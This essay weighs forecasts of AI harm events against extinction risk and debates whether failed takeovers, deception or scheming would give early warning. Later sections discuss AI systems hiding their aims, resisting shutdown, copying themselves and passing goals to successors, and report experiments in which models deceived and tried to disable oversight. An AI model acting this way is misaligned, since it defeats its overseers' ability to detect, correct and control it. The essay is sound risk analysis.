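The most detailed estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the panel, describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on an earlier round, covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 from policy think tanks. This expert group is larger and broader than the 30 or so people who answered as AI experts in 2022.

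Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by the end of 2050. Experts and superforecasters also estimated when such an event would come if one happened. Both groups gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the overall chance gives the last two rows of the table.

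| Median forecast of a major harm event | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| By 2035 (implied) | 31% | 35% | – |
| By 2031 (implied) | about 15% | about 17% | – |

The implied figures are based on the assumption that participants were thinking of an event before 2050. If they assumed only that it would happen eventually, the true figures would be somewhat higher, though the 2031 figure could not exceed 25%.

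Superforecasters thought a major harm event more likely than the experts did. In 2022, however, superforecasters gave AI catastrophe less than a fifth of the probability that AI experts gave it, and AI extinction about an eighth. Their low forecasts for extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless, since they expect AI to kill people, though not on a scale that threatens humanity.

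The damage threshold is much harder to meet than the death threshold. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, while $100 billion is well over half of what Hurricane Katrina cost. Most qualifying events would probably qualify because of deaths, and some would be no larger than accidents that happen every year without AI.

Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The categories don't include an AI system harming people in pursuit of its own goals, although such a system might well carry out a cyberattack.

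The panel also made forecasts of AI catastrophe under two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

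Experts thought a major harm event was at least twelve times as likely as a catastrophe by 2050, even if progress is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it gives society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before that could happen.

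If those forecasters are right, a warning would have to come early. In the rapid scenario, AI matches the best humans by the end of 2030, but the panel's overall forecasts imply about an 85% chance that no major harm event will have happened by 2031. An early event is presumably more likely if progress is rapid, so 85% is too high for that scenario. But unless it is much too high, AI would often match the best humans before it had caused even 50 deaths in a single event.

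Governments may restrict AI before a disaster happens. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is about three times the implied chance of a major harm event by 2031, so they must think governments could act without one. Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and the powers that the EU's AI Act would give regulators from August 2026. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace regulation, or that governments would regulate how people use AI after its release.

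Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

### Thresholds between 50 deaths and 800 million

Forecasters on Metaculus have considered somewhat larger accidents in several versions of the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, each with a different threshold. Around the start of 2025, the community put the chance of an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage at 75%, and the chance of one with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage at 25%. The first forecast had 135 contributors and the second had 36.

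In October 2024 Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record in competitions, estimated the chances that various dangers would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. Six members answered for AI, and their combined estimate was about 10%, less than half the group's estimates for war (23%) or a natural pandemic (22%). The individual answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. One forecaster said they wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

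The 40% forecast may depend heavily on what counts as an AI disaster. The forecaster gave superintelligent AI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. They put the chance of a million deaths in a year at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, so the overall chance was 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. They counted wars fought with AI as well as misuse and AI takeovers. Samotsvety allowed categories to overlap, so a biological weapon that AI invented and someone used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. People might learn nothing about AI from many of the deaths in such a war.

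The highest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. From September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They first assumed that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks.

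On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They gave the highest chance to AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design (21.5%), followed by people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and the concentration of power (18.0%).

The full scale, which MIT FutureTech has published, lists ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths would be catastrophic, but so would $100 billion in financial losses, a global loss of privacy, the global collapse of democracy or a "global breakdown of truth and trust". If a risk might cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, so a financial crash that killed nobody could be catastrophic.

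Some news coverage lost this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) began by reporting that experts saw a 20% chance that AI would, within five years, acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". It gave the alternatives in the definition only further down. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) kept the "or", quoting one of the researchers on the chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The 21.5% figure does not show how likely the experts thought a million deaths were.

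### Why the forecasts do not form a single curve

Because these forecasts cover many levels of harm, one might hope to plot probability against severity and estimate how often smaller disasters would precede larger ones. The table orders the main forecasts by the minimum number of deaths each one specifies.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts, 2026 | AI-driven event: 50 deaths or $100 billion | By 2031 | About 15% (implied) |
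| Same | Same | By 2050 | 62% |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | AI malfunction: 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | 75% |
| Metaculus, late 2024 | AI malfunction: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | 25% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | AI system: over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion within three days | By 2030 | 17% (concerned), 3% (sceptics) |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | AI: over 1 million direct deaths in a year | Ten years | 10% (range 1% to 40%) |
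| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | One type of AI risk: over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or societal collapse | By 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts, 2026 | AI: over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |

The probabilities in these forecasts don't always fall as the threshold rises, although they would have to if the same people had made all the forecasts for the same period and kind of cause. The Metaculus forecasters gave 25% to an event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032. Any such event would easily count as a major harm event, yet the panel's experts gave major harm events of every size only about 15% by 2031. The Metaculus forecast came about eighteen months earlier and so covered a longer period, but this explains only part of the difference.

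The damage thresholds also complicate the order of the forecasts. The 75% forecast has a death threshold twice that of a major harm event, but a damage threshold only a hundredth as high. A faulty AI update that halted airlines and banks for a day could do $1 billion of damage without killing anyone. People who had such a failure in mind could reasonably give a high probability while thinking 100 deaths in one accident unlikely.

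Metaculus also specified malfunctions, which seems to exclude harm done by criminals and armies using a working AI, while the panel included both. An AI risk expert quoted in a presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, thought that AI-enhanced drones had already caused 1,000 to 100,000 additional casualties in the war in Ukraine. On a loose enough reading, AI would have passed the 50-death threshold before the panel answered. The panel's low figure for 2031 suggests that most members required a single event with AI clearly to blame.

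Attribution is no easier for the largest disasters. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the panel gave a 15% chance that a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period by 2100 from any cause, and a 10% chance that AI would cause such deaths. Some forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought the dangers unrelated to AI were substantial. Forecasters who expect AI to play some part in every war, and count all those wars, will give a higher chance of an AI disaster than forecasters who count only wars that AI starts, even if both groups expect the same number of deaths.

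Comparing forecasts from different rows can therefore produce absurd results. The panel gave a 31% chance of a major harm event by 2035, and Samotsvety gave a 10% chance of a million AI deaths in a year by late 2034. Together, they would suggest that about a third of the worlds with a 50-death event also have a year with a million deaths, which neither group forecast. This happens because the panel probably wanted clear attribution, while at least one member of Samotsvety's small group counted AI-powered wars.

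### Why the Delphi figures are higher than the panel's

The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths is 20,000 times the panel's threshold of 50, and both studies used $100 billion for damage. Oddly, the Delphi experts still gave higher probabilities, with over 20% by 2030 for each of two types of risk, while the panel's experts gave about 15% by 2031 for a major harm event of any type.

Much of the difference probably comes from harms with no equivalent in the panel's question. A worldwide loss of privacy or a permanent authoritarian government might involve no deaths and no definite amount of damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian "lock-in" might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

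The panel also asked about an event, while the Delphi experts estimated how much harm a type of risk would cause over five years, and harm can build up gradually without any event. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a Delphi participant who complained that AI had already done substantial harm by this standard. The participant pointed out that if generative AI put 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the damage would exceed $1 million. If two million people lost the same wages, the damage would reach the catastrophic level of $100 billion without any single disaster.

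Losses from cybercrime could add up in the same way. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five years of losses at that level would total more than $100 billion in the United States alone, although AI would be responsible for only part of that. If AI progress is rapid, the panel's experts expect reported losses to reach $70 billion in 2031. A cyberattack would count as a major harm event only if it alone did $100 billion of damage or killed 50 people. Gradual losses can still lead to new laws, but they are less likely to cause the sudden alarm that people expect from a warning shot.

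The two groups also made different assumptions about precautions. Panel members forecast what would actually happen, including any precautions people would take. The Delphi experts first assumed that nobody would take new ones. In a second scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, their estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, slightly below the panel's 15%.

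Two features of the method may have raised the Delphi figures further. First, Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the panel's figures are medians. (Samotsvety's six answers have a mean of 17%, but the group reported about 10% because it took a geometric average of the odds.) Second, the experts had to divide 100 points among five levels. Someone with no idea how to do this might give each level 20, and so give catastrophe a 20% chance. Most of the experts surely did more than this, but the format may help explain why all 24 risks, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people than for others, kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions.

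The participants probably also differed in outlook. Some of the Delphi experts had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. They also note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. That tendency can't be the main reason here, because the panel's superforecasters gave slightly higher figures for a major harm event than its experts did.

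Adding the Delphi risks together would also be a mistake, because they overlap. A single AI-designed pathogen could belong to several of them. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance for the Delphi risks and caution readers against inferring that it is high.

Samotsvety's figure is the only direct estimate here of the chance that AI will kill a million people, and it comes from six forecasters whose estimates differed by a factor of 40. The panel's 62% comes from far more people and has a simpler definition, so it is the better starting point for judging what might come before extinction.

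### How often a major harm event would come before extinction

In the constant-rate model, which treats survivable disasters and extinction as unrelated accidents with a fixed chance each year, a survivable catastrophe came before only about 5% of extinctions. A major harm event is much more common, so it is more likely to come first. A 62% chance of one over the roughly 24.5 years from June 2026 to the end of 2050 implies a rate, r, of about 3.9% a year, because 1 − e^(−24.5r) = 0.62.

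If extinction is rare and equally likely at any point before 2050, the share of extinctions with an earlier major harm event is the average of 1 − e^(−rt) over the period:

1 − 0.62/(24.5r) = 1 − 0.62/0.968 ≈ 36%.

The superforecasters' 70% gives 42%, and the public's 35% gives 19%.

A constant rate fits the panel's own timing fairly well. If a major harm event happens by 2050, a constant rate implies a 51% chance that the first one comes before the end of 2035, close to the panel's 50%. The implied chance that it comes before the end of 2031 is 32%, somewhat higher than the panel's 25%.

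The 36% and the earlier 5% cover different periods because the 2022 calculation ran to 2100, so the next table compares them over the same periods. The 68% is based on the assumption that the panel's rate continues for another fifty years, which its members did not forecast.

| Share of extinctions with an earlier survivable event | Extinctions before 2050 | Extinctions before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
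| Survivable catastrophe (2022 AI experts) | 2% | 5% |
| Major harm event (2026 experts) | 36% | 68% |

Small events are therefore much more likely than large ones to come before extinction, even if nothing connects them to it. They are also very likely to be the first event. The 2022 experts gave extinction a 1.1% chance by 2050, and at that rate a major harm event would come first about 99% of the time. But in the same model, nearly two-thirds of the extinctions before 2050 would still happen with no major harm event before them. The model assumes that the same faults in AI don't cause both. If they did, fewer extinctions would happen without a major harm event first.

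People also need time to respond. In the model, only about 24% of extinctions before 2050 would come at least five years after the first major harm event. In another 12%, the world would have less than five years between that event and extinction to investigate, agree on a remedy and put it into practice.

None of these shares depends on what people would learn from an event. Suppose an AI that manages a power grid misreads a faulty sensor and cuts off a city during a heatwave, killing 60 people. Investigators would learn about sensors, backup systems and how much control to give a machine, but perhaps nothing about whether a more capable AI would hide its aims or resist being switched off. A crash caused by an AI autopilot could be just as uninformative about those risks, and both would count as major harm events. Investigators would learn far more about those risks if an AI broke into a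 hospital network on its own initiative and caused the same number of deaths.

If only one major harm event in five taught people something that could help prevent extinction, the rate of useful events would fall to about 0.8% a year. The share of extinctions before 2050 that follow a useful event would then fall from 36% to 9%. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the panel did not estimate the real proportion.

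## Whether early disasters and extinction would have the same source

People would learn little about extinction from the power-grid failure or the autopilot crash because neither involves an AI with aims of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the same of most AI disasters that humanity survives. If they are right, survivable disasters could be common and come years before extinction, and people could still learn almost nothing from them about what would cause it.

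### Why a superintelligence might give no warning

In the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that could kill everyone could also work out that a clumsy attempt would get it switched off, so it wouldn't make one. An AI that does make a clumsy attempt must therefore be much less capable. Investigators would study this weaker AI and fix whatever had gone wrong with it, but the fault might have little to do with how a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, would behave. Yudkowsky had already stated the consequence in *AGI Ruin* (2022): "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

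They also repeat Soares's point to Carlsmith that harm doesn't grow in proportion to intelligence. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. If so, few of the survivable catastrophes that forecasters predict would come from an AI pursuing its own aims, and most would come from people misusing AI or from accidents.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that "decimates the population". Taken literally, that means killing a tenth of the population, which would be an AI catastrophe. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build an AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had needed to trick the AI into helping, they might say that it was too stupid to notice the trick and that the next one should be more intelligent. Either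 response would bring superintelligence closer. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this view of the companies may be too cynical.

They also allow that a disaster with the wrong cause could lead to the right policy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use a disaster caused by a much weaker AI in the same way. The warning could therefore work even if the early disaster and the later danger had different sources. But somebody would need to have prepared the ban before the disaster, and opponents could fairly object that the ban had nothing to do with what went wrong.

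### Learning from a machine nobody understands

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with engineering fields that learn well from failure. In January 1967, a fire in the cabin of Apollo 1 killed all three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a copper wire near a leaky coolant pipe, where a door had worn away the insulation. Pure oxygen and flammable materials had fed the fire, and the crew could not open the hatch without first releasing the pressure with controls behind the flames. NASA changed the design, and six of its seven later missions to land on the moon succeeded. American air-crash investigators know aircraft so well that fatal accidents stay below one per twenty million flight hours.

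The argument is that AI companies can't investigate like this because they grow their systems through training and don't design the parts. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide. Nobody had worked out what was going wrong inside the models.

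Another page of the supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, describes OceanGate, a company that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. Its submersible had sensors to detect damage to the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that measurements are no use without a theory of which ones indicate danger.

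The story fits at least as well with the conclusion that someone at OceanGate understood the danger and that a better theory might not have changed the managers' minds. In 2018 the company fired its director of marine operations after he told senior managers that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring would not be enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds.

The contrast with Apollo is fair to the current state of AI, but engineers did not always understand their machines so well. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, and their builders learned partly from those accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but reply that humanity can't learn about superintelligence the same way, because a failure would kill everyone. Whether people can learn enough from weaker systems is therefore crucial.

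Even if they can, the public may no longer take warnings seriously. *The Lemoine Effect*, also in the supplement, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that the LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI too early. Other people correctly dismiss it, then find it hard to take the same alarm seriously once the technology has improved. A machine's claim to have feelings is a turning point in science fiction, but when real models made such claims, developers instructed them to treat the question as open.

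Early alarms don't always make people dismiss later ones. Politicians began to take AI risk more seriously in the spring of 2023, only weeks after many people had treated Sydney's threats as a joke. But a long series of small failures, which some people expect to teach the world about the risk, could also get people used to such failures.

### The case for smaller failures first

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is a prominent defender of the view that AI will become dangerous gradually. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he nonetheless accepts much of Yudkowsky's case. He thinks that AI systems might take power in an abrupt coup and that there may never be a clear alarm beforehand. He also argues that companies can build valuable products without solving the alignment problem, so nothing will force them to solve it in time.

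But Christiano thinks Yudkowsky confuses having to succeed on the first potentially fatal attempt with being unable to learn anything before it. Researchers can produce small versions of the failures they fear and test remedies on them. They can even study in advance how an AI might behave well only to deceive its trainers.

Christiano also doubts that AI systems could hide their abilities. Training favours systems that do impressive things, so a system that held back would tend to lose out. Developers also keep training their systems as they become more intelligent, so no system has to become vastly more intelligent in one step. By the time an AI can design deadly nanomachines, an earlier one will have done something slightly less impressive. Other capable AI systems would also exist by then, and some could help with safety research.

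This argument gives good reason to expect that people will see AI's abilities, but much weaker reason to expect that they will see its aims. A system could do its best work at every stage of training and still be waiting for a chance to seize power. The hopeful inference requires warning about both abilities and aims.

A "gradual" takeoff can still be quite fast. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate the world economy has ever reached. Christiano still gave a faster takeoff about a one-third chance. He also expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable within years, or possibly months. By comparison,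 countries adopted the pandemic treaty more than five years after COVID-19 broke out.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI changes the world only when people turn new methods into applications and those applications spread through the economy, and that each stage has its own speed limit. If they are right, AI will take over dangerous work slowly, leaving time for failures while the stakes are still low. Those limits would do less to slow an AI that escaped its developer's computers before anyone had put it to use.

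Christiano's scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019) shows that even a shared source does not guarantee a large warning. Training rewards good performance, and an AI that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, so training may produce many such systems. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and runs, or an automated police system seizes resources to avoid being shut down. These failures have the same source as the final catastrophe. But Christiano writes that if people are good at stopping the small ones, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all".

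The remaining systems behave well until so much depends on them that society could not recover if they failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the collapse. In this story early failures such as embezzlement are common and informative, but no larger disaster occurs before humans lose control. A forecaster who believed it could expect many useful warnings, but no AI catastrophe that stopped short of extinction. Christiano also describes a slower route in which companies and governments pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society, without any single event that everyone would recognise as a disaster.

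A more recent post, *Preparing for a warning shot*, gives further reasons to expect visible failures. AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might misjudge an obstacle that a person would have foreseen. Progress might also stall, leaving the world for years with systems that are dangerous but not overwhelming. Developers also retrain and replace models often, so a model with aims of its own might make a desperate attempt to take control now if it expects retraining to change those aims before it is strong enough to win. It might instead try to pass its aims on to its successor, which would be much harder to see. The post does not claim that any of this makes a prominent warning shot likely.

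### Whether the most overconfident AI would act first

If many AI systems want power, the first to try to take it may be the one that most overestimates its chances. That misjudgement would also make it likely to fail, so humanity would face an incompetent attempt before a competent one. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated the value of the prize.

The strength of this argument depends on how many separate judgements the systems make. Suppose every system is too weak to win, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly believing it is strong enough. With 100 systems that err independently, the chance that at least one acts too soon is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. But if the 100 systems are copies of five models, and all copies of a model make the same mistake, the chance is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. A few companies train the most capable models and run huge numbers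 of copies of each, which supports the lower figure. But copies do different work and see different information, so they might not all reach the same conclusion.

One reply is that AI systems may become able to deceive people and judge their own strength before they are able to take over. They would then wait until they could succeed, so there would be no failed attempts even if every ability improved smoothly. Training might also correct overconfidence, since an AI that often misjudges what it can do will do worse at its tasks. But training mostly tests judgement on tasks that a system can repeat, and an AI can't practise taking over the world. Many human coups fail even though the plotters have every reason to judge their chances carefully.

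Developers' precautions also affect which attempts the public sees. If a company reliably blocks attempts by weak systems, the first attempt that gets through may come from a system strong enough to succeed. The public might not hear about the blocked attempts, even if the company knows about them.

Even a visible attempt might not frighten anyone. Gwern predicts, in a comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, that an early failure will look amateurish and "perhaps even adorable". The selection effect makes this more likely, because it picks out the most foolish attempt. One ridiculous failure could falsely reassure people, but a series of increasingly competent attempts would be harder to dismiss, unless people had got used to them, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

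Attempts at smaller goals are probably a better place to look for warnings. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI tries to take over only if it sees a realistic chance of success. He applies the same reasoning to more modest actions, such as resisting shutdown, copying itself to another computer or deceiving its overseers. These are far easier than conquering the world, so an AI would see a realistic chance of success much earlier. Such actions would reveal something about the AI's aims, and most would kill nobody.

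### What each kind of disaster would teach

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly worry about extinction through loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and people can't stop them. The table sorts survivable catastrophes by what they would reveal about that danger.

| Disaster | What it would reveal about loss of control | Remedy it would suggest | Effect on the danger of loss of control |
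|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release a pathogen that AI helped them design | Almost nothing about AI's aims | Vaccines, checks on orders for DNA, limits on who can use AI | Makes one weapon harder for a hostile AI to use |
| States fight a war with AI weapons | How readily commanders give decisions to machines | Arms control, or better military AI | Lower with arms control, higher with an arms race |
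| AI that runs power or food supplies fails | How much people depend on AI, and how failures spread | Backups, testing, manual controls | Lower if people rely less on AI |
| AI tries to take power and fails | That AI can have such aims and act on them | A halt to development, or repairs to that system | Much lower if the remedy also works on stronger systems |

An infrastructure failure may be a useful warning even if investigators learn nothing from it about AI's aims. In Christiano's story, people lose control because they depend too much on machines that can all fail together, and he thinks they could hardly withstand such a failure without a large effort to reduce that dependence. A food shortage caused by an ordinary software error might persuade them to make that effort. But if engineers instead made the software more reliable, people might rely on it for more.

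The lesson countries would draw from a war is the hardest to predict. Both sides might agree to keep AI away from weapons, as the great powers agreed to limit nuclear arms. Or the loser might conclude that its AI was too slow, and the winner might conclude that it must stay ahead.

Of the four, only a failed takeover would show directly that AI can seek power for itself. Developers could still blame it on a fault in one model, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the next system to be better at hiding.

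The order would change if extinction were more likely to come from people than from AI acting on its own. For someone who mainly fears that a cult will use AI to build a pathogen that kills everyone, a smaller engineered pandemic would be an excellent warning, and a failed AI takeover would be irrelevant. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration divided their estimates of extinction risk among such causes, so a warning might be relevant to one part of an estimate and useless for the others.

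The gap from the 2022 tournament combines all these disasters, and their proportions matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI would seize power if it could. Suppose also that eight of the nine percentage points in the AI experts' gap are misuse, war and accidents, which are equally likely whether or not AI would seize power, and that the other point is failed takeovers, which can happen only if it would. A fifth of the eight points, or 1.6, then falls in cases where AI would seize power, as does the whole point for failed takeovers. Learning only that a survivable catastrophe had happened would therefore raise this person's estimate from 20% to 2.6/9, or 29%. If failed takeovers made up eight points and everything else made up one, the estimate would rise to 91%.

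In practice, people would probably also learn something about what caused a catastrophe. With the first set of numbers, the estimate would then stay at 20% after eight out of nine catastrophes.

The division also changes how often a relevant warning would come before extinction. In the constant-rate model with a 20% chance that AI is dangerous in some lasting way, a survivable catastrophe came before 29% of extinctions. If all the extinctions come from loss of control, and only failed takeovers count as warnings, the share falls to about 3%.

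The eight-to-one split is invented, because the published medians don't divide the gap by cause. But the 2026 expert panel most often expected major harm to come from infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, and many of the reasons forecasters gave for expecting survivors involved war, pathogens or ordinary AI. If such disasters make up most of the gap, even a wide gap is little evidence that people will get a warning about loss of control.

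### What would settle the disagreement

A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Years without a failed takeover attempt would not show that AI systems don't want power, because they could be waiting to take it.

A better test is whether researchers can predict the behaviour of strong models from weak ones. They could measure how often a weak model deceives its users, publish a forecast of how often its successors will, and check the forecast when they are released. Christiano's view would gain support if such forecasts held for several generations and remedies developed on weak models kept working on strong ones. If misbehaviour vanished from tests but continued in ordinary use, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Researchers could also test whether models are getting better at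 judging their own abilities, because the argument from overconfidence depends on models staying bad at this. And if researchers could trace a model's failure to its cause as precisely as NASA traced the fire, the contrast with Apollo would no longer hold.

Evidence so far suggests the same types of misbehaviour recur as models improve. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) summarises two sets of experiments. In the earlier set, five models from four companies schemed in pursuit of goals they had been given, for example by introducing subtle errors or trying to disable oversight. One of them, OpenAI's o1, kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. In the later set, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, found covert actions in newer models from the same four companies and a fifth. Training against covert actions greatly reduced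 them but did not eliminate them.

Weak models therefore gave some warning of what their successors would do. This supports Christiano's view more than the idea that dangerous behaviour will arrive without precedent. But the two sets of experiments measured different things, so they don't show that anyone could have predicted how often the newer models would misbehave. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which behaviour that seemed manageable in small models grew worse in larger ones, and new abilities appeared suddenly. The training also succeeded only partly, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that developers push bad behaviour to the fringes without removing it.

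It is also unclear how much of the misbehaviour is real. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some of it to models performing for researchers. If a model misbehaves because researchers seem to want it to, the result may be better evidence of sycophancy than of power-seeking. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody can yet tell role-play from strategy in these experiments. They consider this dangerous in itself because it lets developers dismiss any result they don't like.

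Like Carlsmith, they expect that models may misbehave less in experiments as they get better at recognising tests, even if their tendencies stay the same. How models behave in ordinary use, where they have less reason to suspect a test, may therefore be better evidence of those tendencies than how they behave in experiments.

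## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 have taught

Outside experiments, AI systems have already broken rules and helped people commit crimes. Several such incidents in 2025 and 2026 alarmed specialists or the public, though they did very little damage compared with the catastrophes in the forecasts. In 2026 the US government and the largest AI companies adopted safety measures without waiting for a disaster. These events are a first test of the claim that the most useful warnings kill few people or none.

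### Eight conditions for an effective warning

Some researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI have listed eight conditions that an event must meet to bring about an effective response:

1. It is likely enough to happen at all.
2. It comes while there is still time to act.
3. It makes a strong impression on people.
4. It happens suddenly, so that people don't get used to it by degrees.
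5. It surprises the people whose minds need to change.
6. They blame AI for it, rightly or wrongly.
7. It turns them against further AI development and doesn't make them want more AI.
8. Someone with influence has a workable policy ready.

An event can meet some of these conditions and fail badly on others. Footage of armed robots fighting people is frightening, but in Ukraine such machines arrived gradually, and journalists covered them as defence industry news. Ukraine's general staff credits the robots with cutting casualties among its soldiers by up to 30%, so people who see the footage may want their own army to have them too.

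Two cyberattacks that predate capable AI agents drew very different levels of public attention. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

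The paper that lists the eight conditions calls it quite plausible that no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response, and it advises governments to act now. Some of the conditions are probably linked, so meeting all eight may be less difficult than it looks. People are more likely to turn against AI, for example, if they are sure that AI was to blame. The list is also strict, because it requires a backlash against AI development. A company that studies an accident and repairs its safeguards has learned something useful even if the public never hears about it.

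*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. It argues that small, alarming events have already shaped the debate about AI, and that a concrete failure can make it politically possible to discuss pauses or compulsory oversight, because governments find it easier to respond to failures than to predictions. Because the response could still be good or bad, the post argues for deciding how to respond before panic and self-interest set in.

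### Four incidents

In 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted a spying campaign against about 30 banks, chemical makers, technology firms and government agencies. The company concluded with high confidence that a hacking group linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude, and that AI had run 80 to 90% of the operation, according to The BL:UF's *AᵢPOCALYPSE NOW?* (2026). Anthropic argued that it should keep developing such models because the abilities that helped the attackers are also crucial for defence. Anyone who accepts that argument will want more AI after an attack like this, so the campaign largely fails the seventh condition.

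Hackers also broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 and exposed large amounts of private data. Their speed was a clear sign that they had used AI agents. But people had expected crimes like this for years, and the natural lesson was that governments need better computer security.

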